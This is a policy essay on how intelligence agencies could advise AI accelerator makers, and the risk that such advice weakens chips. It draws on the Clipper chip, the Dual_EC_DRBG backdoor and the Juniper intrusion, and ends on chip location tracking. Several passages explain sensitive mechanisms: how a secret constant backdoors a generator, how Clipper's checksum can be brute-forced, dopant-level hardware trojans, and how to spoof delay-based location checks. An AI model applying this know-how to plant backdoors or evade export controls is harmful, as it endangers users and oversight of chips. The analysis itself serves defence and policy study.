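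The Potomac Institute warned in 2018 that the Defense Department was at "very high risk" of soon losing GlobalFoundries altogether, but in 2023 the company signed a new ten-year contract worth up to $3.1 billion, with $17.3 million paid at the start (Munoz, *US DoD signs billion-dollar semiconductor deal*). Washington Technology's *IBM awarded $576M DOD chip manufacturing contract* (2024) describes another ten-year contract, for IBM to create a secure environment for developing chips in support of that programme. A small customer can evidently keep a supplier for decades if it accepts older technology, which is often adequate for a weapon but not for a leading AI accelerator.

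The Potomac Institute proposed split manufacturing as a remedy, in which a commercial factory would make the transistors and a secure government plant would add the wiring that connects them. The commercial factory's staff would not know exactly what the chip did, and any suitable factory could make the transistors. For AI accelerators, though, the government plant would have to handle a large commercial volume and keep up with each new process. That kind of expense is why the government had relied on IBM.

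The programme's history is only partly relevant to agency advice on accelerators. The programme fell behind because the government needed separate production lines for chips that almost nobody else wanted. If an agency asks Nvidia to add a regulator, TSMC can still make the chip, so the request need not make the product obsolete.

### The move to ordinary factories

The Defense Department eventually reached a similar conclusion about where to make its chips. In *The U.S. Defense Department's New Thinking on Microelectronics Security* (2019), the department called the trusted-foundry model outdated and proposed treating every part of the supply chain as potentially compromised. Mark Lewis, who led the department's technology modernisation, said in May 2020 that it wanted the most advanced chips, "which we do not have today" (quoted in DefenceTalk).

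Under the new method, a programme estimates how an attacker could tamper with or copy its chip, chooses countermeasures and justifies the risks that remain. Defence laboratories then check the analysis. A U.S. Air Force report says the advantage is that programmes can use commercial factories without requiring secret facilities or cleared workers. The requirement for cleared workers had been a large part of the problem. Defence officials told the Inspector General that a successful modern factory needs such specialised engineers that it has to recruit worldwide, so none of the most advanced factories was an approved trusted foundry.

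The department planned for the NSA to co-lead work on the method with a naval laboratory and to supply the threat analysis. In April 2021 the agency declined because it couldn't expand its capacity in time. It offered to help in a smaller role and sent an estimate of the resources it would need. The department also missed a January 2021 legal deadline for new security standards, which officials blamed on a late start, the pandemic and staff turnover. In April 2022 a senior defence official told the Inspector General that the department couldn't plan a full transition until someone had proved that the method worked.

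The NSA's refusal is probably the evidence here that matters most to the AI proposal. The agency lacked the capacity to lead a defence programme that had asked for it by name, yet the proposal's supporters assume it has experts to spare. AI accelerators could require more work than that programme. In the earlier example, six companies that each start a new chip every year have 18 designs in progress at any time.

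Recruiting more experts would be slow. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) notes that federal hiring typically takes months and that most people with current AI expertise work outside government. New recruits also need clearances. In September 2026, about 250 prospective CISA employees were waiting for theirs (DiMolfetta, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, 2026). The NSA has grown more interested in AI since 2021 and may now give accelerators a higher priority, but it would at first have to take experts off other work.

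### Intel's Secure Enclave and the classified clouds

The government still funds secure factories. In September 2024 it awarded Intel up to $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to produce advanced chips for the military (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply*). Unlike the old IBM line, the programme can use a process that Intel also needs for its own newest processors, so the government doesn't have to pay alone to keep that process current.

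A separate defence programme, RAMP-C, paid Nvidia and other companies to run test chips on that process, called 18A, until the programme ended in July 2026 (James, 2026, *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others*). Participants could now move to larger production under Secure Enclave, according to Smith (2026, *Intel Foundry Wraps RAMP-C, Shifts Focus to Secure Enclave*). Large AI accelerators are still a long way off there. Intel announced its first outside customer for 18A only in November 2026, without naming it (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). Nvidia would also have to redo the physical layout of a chip designed for TSMC's process. Secure Enclave might protect a chip from tampering in a foreign factory, but the designers would not learn about the voltage attack through it.

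The closest precedents for data centres are the cloud regions that Amazon and other companies run for American intelligence agencies. These are separate data centres for classified work, with no connection to the public internet. Amazon opened the first for the CIA in 2014, which shows that a large commercial company can build secret facilities and run them for more than a decade.

However, these facilities have struggled to keep up with AI. By May 2026 the agencies lacked enough of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The agencies hadn't budgeted for suitable buildings, which need liquid cooling and far more power. Even with the money, they would face a long delay, because companies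 can't quickly convert a commercial data centre for classified work.

The agencies' late budgeting explains part of the delay, so it doesn't show that secure data centres must always be a generation behind. But an AI laboratory that moved its training into such facilities would need to order each new secure data centre at the same time as the chips, before it knew exactly how much power and cooling the chips would need.

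### What the government can offer or demand

The government could speed up cooperation by buying more chips. In May 2026 the White House approved a request for $9 billion to equip the spy agencies with advanced chips and suitable data centres. Congress still had to approve the money, though officials were already redirecting $800 million. Even if all $9 billion went to Nvidia, it would equal about 8% of the company's revenue in the quarter it reported in November 2026, or just under 2% of annual revenue at that rate. The Trusted Foundry contract was a similarly small share of GlobalFoundries' business.

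The government is too small a customer to dictate the architecture of a mass-market chip. It can get cheap changes, such as the switch Intel added for a government programme, and a change to the voltage regulator might be another. To get an expensive change, it would need the large cloud companies to demand it as well. They could do so through their purchase contracts, as Thiergart and colleagues advise.

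Federal land could be a stronger incentive for data centres. In 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposed that the government create special zones where companies could build huge AI clusters quickly, with help on permits and power, if they accepted strict security requirements. The attraction for companies is getting power sooner, because a new transmission line takes ten years on average. Cheap electricity alone would not persuade them. By IFP's figures, the hardware for each accelerator costs about $11,250 a year over four years, and its power costs only 5% of that.

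The proposal addresses knowledge as well as cost, because IFP thinks private companies need help from the intelligence agencies to stop the strongest attackers. An order that President Biden issued in January 2025 offered federal sites with security conditions that IFP considered too weak. President Trump replaced it that July with an order to speed up permits. Offering land gives the government little influence over chips, though, because a designer such as Nvidia doesn't need a federal site to design them.

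Subsidies have the same limitation, because most of the money goes to factories. Congress provided $39 billion under the CHIPS Act of 2022 for building and modernising chip plants and related facilities, according to the GAO. The government could attach security conditions to such payments, but recipients can't always rely on the money. The GAO found that the Commerce Department had cancelled one large chip research award in 2025 and cancelled or paused others. A company is unlikely to redesign a three-year product for a payment that the next officials might stop.

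The government can also impose legal duties. If a duty applies to every American chip designer from the same date, careful companies need not fear losing to careless domestic competitors. It doesn't bind foreign competitors, and lawmakers can't describe a secret attack in a public statute. But they could require each large designer to employ several architects with security clearances and maintain a secure room, and leave the technical details to confidential instructions.

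Officials sometimes get cooperation without a law. In 2026 the White House put the NSA in charge of a group that arranges government access to new AI models before release. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes the arrangement as informal and secret, and says laboratories probably comply because resisting would hurt them more. Such pressure works quickly, but a company that gives in gets no clear protection from lawsuits and can't plan around rules it hasn't seen.

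### Which remedy solves which problem

| Remedy | Difficulty it would remove | Difficulty that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing several architects and a room in advance | The eight-month wait | Colleagues still can't hear the reason |
| Faster government vetting | Part of the wait | The need for a sponsor and for citizenship |
| Private vetting | Unchecked staff, including foreign citizens | No access to government secrets |
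| Loading sensitive settings after manufacture | Export limits on foreign factories | New circuits remain visible |
| Permanent information-sharing law | Fear of lawsuits over sharing threats | Responsibility for advice that fails |
| Review at the company's offices | Copies of the design leaving the building | What reviewers remember |
| Government purchases | The cost of small changes | Too little influence over large ones |
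| Federal land and permits | Reluctance to pay for secure data centres | Little influence over chip designers |
| The same legal duty for all | Fear of losing to domestic competitors | Foreign competitors |
| More experts at the agency | Too few reviewers for the number of designs | Slow hiring and clearance |

Clearing people in advance would help most with the voltage requirement. If ten architects already had clearances and a room was already approved, the NSA could brief them in the first week of January 2027, leaving almost six months for the engineering. The government would have to sponsor and vet these people before it knew of any secret worth telling them, and in some years it might have nothing useful to tell them. Even so, ten clearances and a room would cost very little compared with delaying a leading chip by three months.

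## The risk that an agency weakens what it helps to design

With ten security-cleared architects and an approved room, the NSA could influence a chip's design within days of learning about an attack. That helps customers only if the agency wants the chip to be secure, and the NSA sometimes has reason to want a product to be less secure. It probably weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, the suspect random-number generator, for such a reason.

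### What an agency gains from a flaw

Foreign governments use much of the same equipment as Americans do. An American laboratory and a foreign ministry may use the same accelerators, so a flaw that helps the NSA spy on the ministry also endangers the laboratory. American officials most like to keep flaws that they think no other country can exploit, which they call NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". Such a flaw seems to let the NSA spy without endangering Americans, as long as the officials are right that no other country can exploit it.

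An agency can benefit from a weak design without planting a flaw in it. Its staff may notice a designer's mistake during a review and not mention it, or recommend a weaker option, such as the shorter key in the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Silence is the hardest to detect, because the company can't tell whether a reviewer found nothing or found a mistake and kept quiet.

The most direct public evidence about chips dates from September 2013, when *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and ProPublica reported on NSA documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had copied. The documents described the SIGINT Enabling Project, a programme that cost about $250 million a year. Its aims included inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and influencing technical standards. According to the *Times*, the project had found ways into some of the encryption chips that businesses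 and governments used, either by working with chipmakers on backdoors or by exploiting existing flaws. The published extracts did not name the chips. Outsiders cannot tell which of the two methods the agency used, and the difference would matter greatly to a company considering the NSA's help.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls with DES. The government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the NSA hurriedly drew up an encryption system with a built-in way for the government to listen, and that AT&T agreed to use it instead. In return the government promised to buy a large number of the devices, at more than $1,000 each. It could also apply pressure through export law, because strong encryption needed an arms licence for export, while products with the NSA's system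 could be exported freely. The government announced Clipper, the chip that ran this system, in April 1993.

Clipper encrypted calls with Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. At the start of each call, the chip sent a 128-bit message called the law enforcement access field, or LEAF, which had three parts:

- the chip's serial number (32 bits)
- the key for that call, encrypted under a "unit key" that belonged to that chip alone (80 bits)
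- a checksum, a short number that the receiver used to test whether the message was valid (16 bits)

The chip then encrypted the whole message under a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared. Investigators who had recorded a call would remove this outer layer and read the serial number. Two separate agencies each held one share of the matching unit key, and neither share was any use alone:

unit key = share 1 ⊕ share 2

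With the unit key, the investigators could decrypt the key for the call, and then the call. This worked only if the caller had sent a genuine LEAF, so the receiving chip refused to decrypt anything until it had a valid one. But that chip didn't have the caller's unit key, so it couldn't check the serial number or the encrypted key. It could test only the checksum, which has 2¹⁶ possible values, so about one in 65,536 random LEAFs would pass.

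Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, worked this out in 1994 by experimenting with a card that contained a similar chip. A user could feed random messages to his own chip until it accepted one, then send that one to the other party. The other chip would accept it too, and investigators would recover a meaningless serial number and a useless key. At an assumed 25 tries a second, the search would take 44 minutes on average. That delay would be a nuisance before a phone call but not before sending a stored file. A 32-bit checksum would have raised the time to more than five years, though the designers would have had to find room for another 16 bits.

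In a 1994 statement preserved in a mailing-list archive as *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*, NIST argued that Clipper met its basic objective because it gave users very secure communications and still let police carry out lawful wiretaps. That was true for users who followed the rules, but the government mainly wanted access to criminals' calls, and criminals had the most reason to cheat. Frankel and Yung later described further attacks on the chip in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*.

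The government announced Clipper's access mechanism in advance, so its intent was clear. The short checksum was a mistake that harmed the government's own purpose. Evidently, an agency with excellent cryptographers can make mistakes even in a chip it wants to work. The NSA handled the discovery well. It had given Blaze the card, agreed beforehand that he could publish, and took the result with good humour. In 1998 it published the Skipjack cipher, and nobody has since found a backdoor in it.

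Clipper also failed commercially. AT&T was the only company to release a full product with it, partly because software could by then encrypt almost for free.

### How Dual_EC_DRBG could betray its users

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so every secure device, including an accelerator's root of trust, needs a source of random numbers. Most devices use a generator that expands a small secret number, called the state, into a long stream of numbers. An attacker who learns the state can calculate the keys without breaking the cipher. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four such generators, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It was a strange choice because it was much slower than the alternatives and its output was less random, as *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) points out.

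The generator works with an elliptic curve, on which mathematicians have defined a way of adding points. Adding a point *P* to itself *s* times gives *sP*. This is easy to calculate, but as far as the public knows, nobody can work back from *sP* to *s* on a well-chosen curve with today's computers. The standard fixes two points, *P* and *Q*. If the state is *s*, and *x*( ) means the first coordinate of a point, then each step produces

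output = *x*(*sQ*)

next state = *x*(*sP*)

Someone who sees the output can't find *s*. But suppose that whoever chose the constants first picked a secret number *d* and then set *P* = *dQ*. Multiplying the point behind the output by *d* gives

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

The first coordinate of *sP* is the next state, so the person who knows *d* can calculate everything the generator will produce from then on. The generator makes this slightly harder by withholding 2 of the 32 bytes of each coordinate, which leaves 65,536 possibilities, few enough for a computer to try quickly. This was a pure NOBUS flaw, because anyone who doesn't know *d* would have to break elliptic-curve cryptography to exploit it.

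Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, presented the attack at a cryptography conference in August 2007. According to the website *Dual EC DRBG*, others had noticed it earlier without drawing public attention to it, and John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, later traced the first warning to a standards committee meeting. Shumow and Ferguson could not tell whether anyone had kept a *d*. NIST left the generator in its standard for years. An optional feature in the 2006 version, which mixed in fresh randomness, happened to block the attack, but Wong (2015), in *Juniper's backdoor*, notes that a 2007 revision made the attack possible again.

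Drawing on the 2013 disclosures, reporters linked the generator to the SIGINT Enabling Project, and within days NIST advised against using it. NIST removed it from a draft revision of the standard in April 2014 and from the final version in June 2015. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in a widely used software library. RSA denied knowingly weakening its product. Michael Wertheimer, a former research director of the NSA, wrote in 2015 that the agency should have stopped supporting the generator after the 2007 warning, but he did not admit to a backdoor.

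Nobody has published *d*, so the proof is incomplete. But in a 2004 email that NIST later released, a contractor told Kelsey that the NSA had rejected a more open way of choosing *Q*, and that he was not allowed to discuss this in public. A deliberate backdoor is a far likelier explanation than carelessness.

### The intruder at Juniper

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, added Dual_EC_DRBG in 2008 to its NetScreen devices, which companies use to encrypt traffic between offices. Juniper replaced the standard's *Q* with its own, and said it also passed the output through a second, unrelated generator. Either precaution should have kept out anyone who knew the NSA's *d*.

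In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) reverse-engineered the software and found that the second generator never ran. A loop was supposed to run it until a counter passed 31, but the previous step had already set the counter to 32. The devices therefore sent out raw Dual_EC_DRBG output.

The same 2008 release also lengthened a random value that each device sends unencrypted when it sets up a connection, from 20 bytes to 32. An eavesdropper who knows *d* has to guess whatever part of the coordinate he can't see, so the length matters enormously:

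| Bytes visible, out of 32 | Possibilities to try |
|---|---|
| 20 | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| 26 | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 30 | 65,536 |

The longer value contained 30 bytes of one coordinate. Checkoway and colleagues know of no security benefit from making it longer than 20 bytes. The devices also usually generated this public value before the secret key for the same connection, so an eavesdropper could calculate the key from the value. Juniper may have made these changes innocently, but together they allowed anyone with the right *d* to decrypt a single recorded connection.

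In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its software. The intruder had broken the encryption by changing little more than Juniper's *Q*, replacing it with another point whose *d* the intruder presumably knew. The devices kept working normally. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed the danger by putting their own *Q* on a real device and decrypting its traffic.

Customers had been using the altered software since 2012. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that investigators had linked the intrusion to Chinese state hackers, and that the Pentagon had made Dual_EC_DRBG a condition of some contracts with Juniper. If both reports are right, the Pentagon used its purchasing power to get the algorithm into an American product, and Chinese state hackers then altered it to give themselves access.

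Officials who rely on NOBUS tend to think about whether an enemy could discover the secret number. The intruder at Juniper did not need to discover it, because anyone who can edit the software can install a new constant. An attacker with the maker's signing key could do the same to a constant in an accelerator's firmware. A constant built into the circuits is safer only after tapeout, because hundreds of engineers and several suppliers handle the design files before then.

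### Reasons to expect honest advice

Defenders of agency involvement reply that intelligence agencies now depend on commercial chips too, so an agency that weakened those chips would expose its own secrets. The NSA lets agencies protect classified data with pairs of commercial encryptors, and the intelligence agencies want thousands of Nvidia's accelerators for their own use.

This is a good argument against crude flaws, but a weak one against NOBUS flaws, which an agency believes only it can use. NIST's standard applied to the American government's own computers, yet it included Dual_EC_DRBG. An agency can also protect its own copies. Intel's hidden switch for turning off the Management Engine gave government users a safer setting that other customers didn't know about. Agencies also run their most sensitive work on isolated networks, where a backdoor that needs an internet connection would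 do little harm.

A second reply is that agency advice has sometimes made products stronger, as it did with DES. Another example is SHA, an NSA design for computing short fingerprints of files, which NIST published in 1993. In 1995 the NSA had it changed, adding one small rotation of bits, and said only that this corrected a flaw. In 1998 two French cryptographers, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, published an attack that worked on the original version but not on the corrected one. In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows verified certificates, and took public credit for the report. Attackers could have used the flaw to forge signatures.

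These cases make it unreasonable to treat every NSA suggestion as sabotage. But the NSA corrected SHA in the same decade it designed Clipper, and the standard that contained Dual_EC_DRBG also contained three generators that cryptographers still trust. A company therefore can't infer from one piece of good advice that the next will be good. Outsiders could also check the NSA's changes to DES and SHA because both algorithms were public.

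### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The third reply is that the United States has a procedure for resolving the conflict, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. An agency that finds a new flaw must normally submit it to a board of about ten departments, including Commerce and the Treasury as well as the intelligence agencies. The NSA provides the secretariat. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence.

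In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. In 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws, ten of which it had considered in earlier years and kept. These figures don't measure how many flaws the government still holds, how serious they are, or how long it used the disclosed flaws before reporting them. Former officials told *The Washington Post* that the NSA had used the flaw behind the WannaCry attack for more than five years, and the agency warned Microsoft only after losing control of the tool that exploited it.

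Agencies don't have to submit every flaw to the board. The rules make exceptions for flaws covered by agreements with partners and for sensitive operations, and the agency reports these flaws to the board's chair instead. The details of the exceptions are in a classified annex. An agency reviewing an accelerator would probably sign a confidentiality agreement with the maker, and it is unclear whether flaws it found would then fall under the partner exception. The process covers flaws that agencies discover or acquire, but nothing in the published rules clearly requires an agency to submit a weakness that it designed, such as a constant with a known *d*. The process is a policy, so a president can change it without asking Congress.

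If a chip's circuits contain a flaw, owners may have to wait two or three years for a corrected chip, and a public warning would help attackers in the meantime. Officials would therefore have an honest reason to keep the flaw quiet, but outsiders could not tell whether they were protecting owners or keeping the flaw to exploit it. Officials could avoid much of this problem by telling the maker in confidence, so that it could at least protect the next generation of chips.

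### The December 2026 reports on encryption research

In late 2026 the NSA faced the same conflict over mathematical discoveries made by AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

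The next day Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The report, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relies on two unnamed people. One said that Anthropic had stopped in October, and both said that Google's work had stopped in November. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what customers could do with commercial models, and give the agency a "first look" at important code-breaking results. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

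In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) attributes the request to the Trump administration and is less sure that every company complied. He reports that one fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the research and use it to break encryption. He thinks the government acted sensibly, though he compares its unpublicised scrutiny of new models to "a secret regulatory regime".

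The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) reports that the NSA responded on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". This leaves open whether the NSA asked for a pause, because an agency could halt one line of research and still believe it was not slowing technology in general. Lotz also quotes the NSA as saying it is "simultaneously advancing research that improves national security", which could be true whether or not it asked for a pause.

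The NSA's public conduct mostly suggests a defensive motive. On 2 December it told owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, and it joined other agencies in a wider public statement. An agency that cared only about eavesdropping would probably not urge people to abandon encryption it could soon break. Even Soghoian (2026), a strong critic, concedes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the NSA has been the most useful source of technical information.

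The proposed first look is more worrying because it would let the country's code-breakers know of a flaw before the people relying on the encryption did. Even if everyone later switched to other encryption, the NSA could use the flaw to read traffic it had already recorded. Soghoian also asks whether the agency knew of the weaknesses before the AI companies did, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes his complaint that outsiders never know whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge at the agency.

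None of the reports accuses the NSA of weakening a product, but if they are accurate, the agency stopped research at three of the world's largest AI developers without a published order, and the public found out from journalists. Some in the industry welcome this, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking. A chip designer that depended on the NSA for threat briefings would find a similar request hard to refuse.

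Juniper's devices ran Dual_EC_DRBG on a widely used elliptic curve called P-256. According to Soghoian, Schneier said a reliable source had told him the curve was "broken", though cryptographers use that word even for weaknesses that may be far from practical to exploit. The rumour is unconfirmed, but a practical attack on the curve would let outsiders calculate *d* from the public constants and use the backdoor, so it would no longer be NOBUS.

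### Safeguards for a closed chip design

A company can start by recording every change an agency asks for, who asked and why. If the reason is secret, the record can name the cleared architect who has heard it. This takes almost no effort and works even if the design is completely closed. The email about Dual_EC_DRBG became important evidence because someone at NIST had asked in writing where *Q* came from. The record would discourage an agency from proposing something it couldn't defend later, though it wouldn't show what reviewers notice but don't mention.

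Constants need particular care. A designer can derive them by a published procedure from the digits of a number that nobody controls, such as π, so that others can repeat the calculation. NIST's standard described a way for users to generate their own points, but products that needed federal certification had to use the points supplied in the standard.

Reproducible constants do not fully protect a standard, because someone still chooses the procedure that generates them. Bernstein (2016), in *Standardization for the black hat*, a satirical talk that pretends to advise saboteurs, draws on research into manipulating curve standards this way. Suppose a saboteur can choose among 20 famous numbers, ten scrambling functions, ten ways of writing the number down and ten ways of searching for a suitable curve. These combine into 20,000 respectable-looking procedures. If one curve in 5,000 has a weakness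 that only the saboteur knows about, about four of the procedures will produce a weak curve. The company should therefore choose the constants itself, or use ones that cryptographers settled on before the agency got involved. An accelerator needs few of them. AES, the cipher on Nvidia's links, came from an open international competition, and its designers explained how they chose its constants.

Publishing the design is probably the best safeguard available for a chip's root of trust, the part that holds the keys. Any cryptographer could then examine a change made on an agency's advice. A company that published a whole accelerator design would give its most valuable secrets to competitors, but the root of trust is small and gives a chip little commercial advantage. In 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust in data-centre chips.

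An open design doesn't guarantee that the factory followed it. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues described how to sabotage a random-number generator, modelled on one of Intel's, by altering only the trace chemicals that control how its transistors behave. The circuit looked normal under an ordinary microscope and its output passed the standard tests, but someone who knew about the change might have to try only about four billion possibilities to guess that output, instead of 2¹²⁸. Other researchers later showed that an electron microscope can detect such changes, though only in chips that a buyer takes apart.

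For the closed parts, the company can hire an independent laboratory to compare the design before and after each change an agency has requested. The reviewers need to ask whether the change would help somebody who knew something they don't, and they can do this without knowing the agency's secret reason for it. Harmful changes can look like improvements. A longer random value sounds safer than a short one, but at Juniper it made the attack practical. Outsiders found the flaws in both Clipper and Juniper's devices without the designers' plans, so reviewers who have the plans should do better. Somebody also has to act on what the reviewers find, and NIST did not remove Dual_EC_DRBG after the 2007 warning.

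Governments can also separate the advisers from the hackers. In December 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended making the NSA's defensive arm a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its defensive and offensive directorates in 2016, though it created a new Cybersecurity Directorate in 2019. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a public defensive role and its own chief executive, who chairs the committee that decides hard cases about whether to disclose flaws. But it is part of GCHQ, so its staff ultimately answer to the head of an agency that also hacks. Germany separates the two jobs more fully. Its information-security office, the BSI, grew out of the foreign intelligence service's cipher branch and has belonged to the interior ministry since 1991.

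The drawback of full separation is that a defensive office can pass on only what the agency's hackers choose to tell it. Such an office would still be useful as a go-between in accelerator design. The NSA could describe an attack to cleared staff at NIST or CISA, who could work out the requirement with the company. The NSA would then warn of the attack without choosing the remedy or seeing the whole design.

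Legislators can ask about an agency's programmes more easily than about circuit designs. A congressional committee could demand a list of every commercial product for which an agency had requested a change, and have security-cleared technical staff compare it with the companies' own records. But the committee would depend on the agency's cooperation. Reuters reported in 2020 that the NSA had told Senator Ron Wyden's staff about an internal report on the lessons of the Juniper affair, and later said it couldn't find the document. In Britain, an independent commissioner, usually a senior judge, reviews how GCHQ decides which flaws to keep secret. The commissioner has regular access, but the public sees only a summary.

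For a closed accelerator, the most workable arrangement is for the agency to describe the attack and the company to design the defence, with an open root of trust and an outside laboratory checking every requested change. This would have made Dual_EC_DRBG very hard to introduce, because the NSA could not have supplied both the random-number generator and its constants. It would not stop an agency from keeping quiet about flaws it finds, so the company should keep paying others to attack its chips and never treat an agency's review as proof that no flaws remain.

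## Foreign customers and the suspicion of hidden access

An outside laboratory might convince an American buyer that the NSA's advice did not harm an accelerator, but a foreign ministry is harder to convince because the agency that advised the maker may also be spying on the ministry. If its officials hear of the NSA's role and can't check what the agency did, the maker may lose the sale even if the chip is sound.

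### Why buyers judge the maker

Nvidia's Hopper accelerators each have 80 billion transistors. A laboratory that takes a chip apart to look for tampering compares pictures of each layer with those of a trusted reference copy, or "golden chip". According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), good pictures of the layer where wiring meets transistors cost 16 times as much as pictures of a wiring layer, so laboratories can check only a few chips. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) estimates that just recording an image of a modern chip with a conventional laser microscope would take between several hours and tens of days. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) predicts that imaging a whole chip to reveal altered trace chemicals would be costly and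 difficult.

If a foreign service has altered one chip in every hundred, a buyer who wants a 95% chance of catching at least one has to destroy about 300 chips, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. At an assumed $30,000 each, those chips would cost $9 million, excluding laboratory fees. If the designer put a backdoor in every chip, the golden chip used as the reference would have it too, so comparing the chips would not reveal it. The buyer would then need the design and people able to read it.

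Most buyers ask whom the maker answers to, but they can get the answer wrong. Governments trusted Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, partly because Switzerland was neutral. The CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company since 1970 and weakened many of its machines. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, and his suspicions later became public. According to a CIA history that *The Washington Post* described in 2020, several customers, including Italy and Saudi Arabia, then cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran resumed buying almost immediately.

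### The H20 dispute

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened accelerator for China, to comply with American export limits. The US government effectively banned it in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reported the regulator's claim that tracking and remote-shutdown technology in the chip amounted to a backdoor. The regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents, according to Fortune (2025). It published no technical evidence, but cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and unnamed American experts who had supposedly called Nvidia's tracking technology mature. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that such a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

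Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. A few days later it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which cites the Clipper chip as a warning and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. The company accepts optional software for monitoring and repair if the user knows about it and consents. A company under a secret order might issue an equally clear denial, and Nvidia can't rule out flaws that someone else has planted.

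Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that by 12 August 2025 Chinese officials had sent companies notices discouraging use of Nvidia's H20, most strongly for government and security work. H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter ending in October.

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a stronger chip, the H200, if the US government received 25%. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came only in August 2026. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China. Dobler (2026) reported in *Nvidia verkauft keine H200-Chips mehr in China* that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress,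 ended H200 sales to China in November.

Suspicion is only one cause of this loss. American bans stopped some of the sales, and Chinese officials want to build up their own chip industry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that these officials can approve imports selectively or make them conditional on purchases of Chinese chips. Private buyers seem less worried than the regulator. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. People who buy smuggled chips presumably don't expect the chips to expose them, or they run the chips on isolated networks.

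The Chinese regulator made its accusation although nobody had shown that an American agency helped to design the H20. Publicly known NSA involvement would give such a regulator something true to cite. This happened to Intel in October 2024, when the Cybersecurity Association of China called for a review of its products and cited the hidden High Assurance Platform switch, which turns off most of the Management Engine. The association argued that the NSA could use the switch to protect its own machines and leave everyone else's exposed. The switch had made some computers safer, but the association treated it as evidence of a plot, which was easier to do because Intel had left it undocumented.

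### How a chip can report its location

American lawmakers want to track accelerators because smugglers often buy them legally in a third country, such as Malaysia, and then ship them to China. The leading method measures delay. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with the secret key it also uses for attestation. The server times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

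greatest possible distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is at most 400 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds. Timing the response shows roughly which region the chip is in, without reading the data the chip is processing.

A slow reply proves little, because busy networks cause delays too. If the operator allows for this by accepting any reply under 30 milliseconds, a chip in Shenzhen with a direct private line to Singapore could pass. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn of this trick and of attackers who take over a landmark server. They add that the method can't track chips in transit or in a warehouse. An attacker who steals a chip's key could also answer from anywhere.

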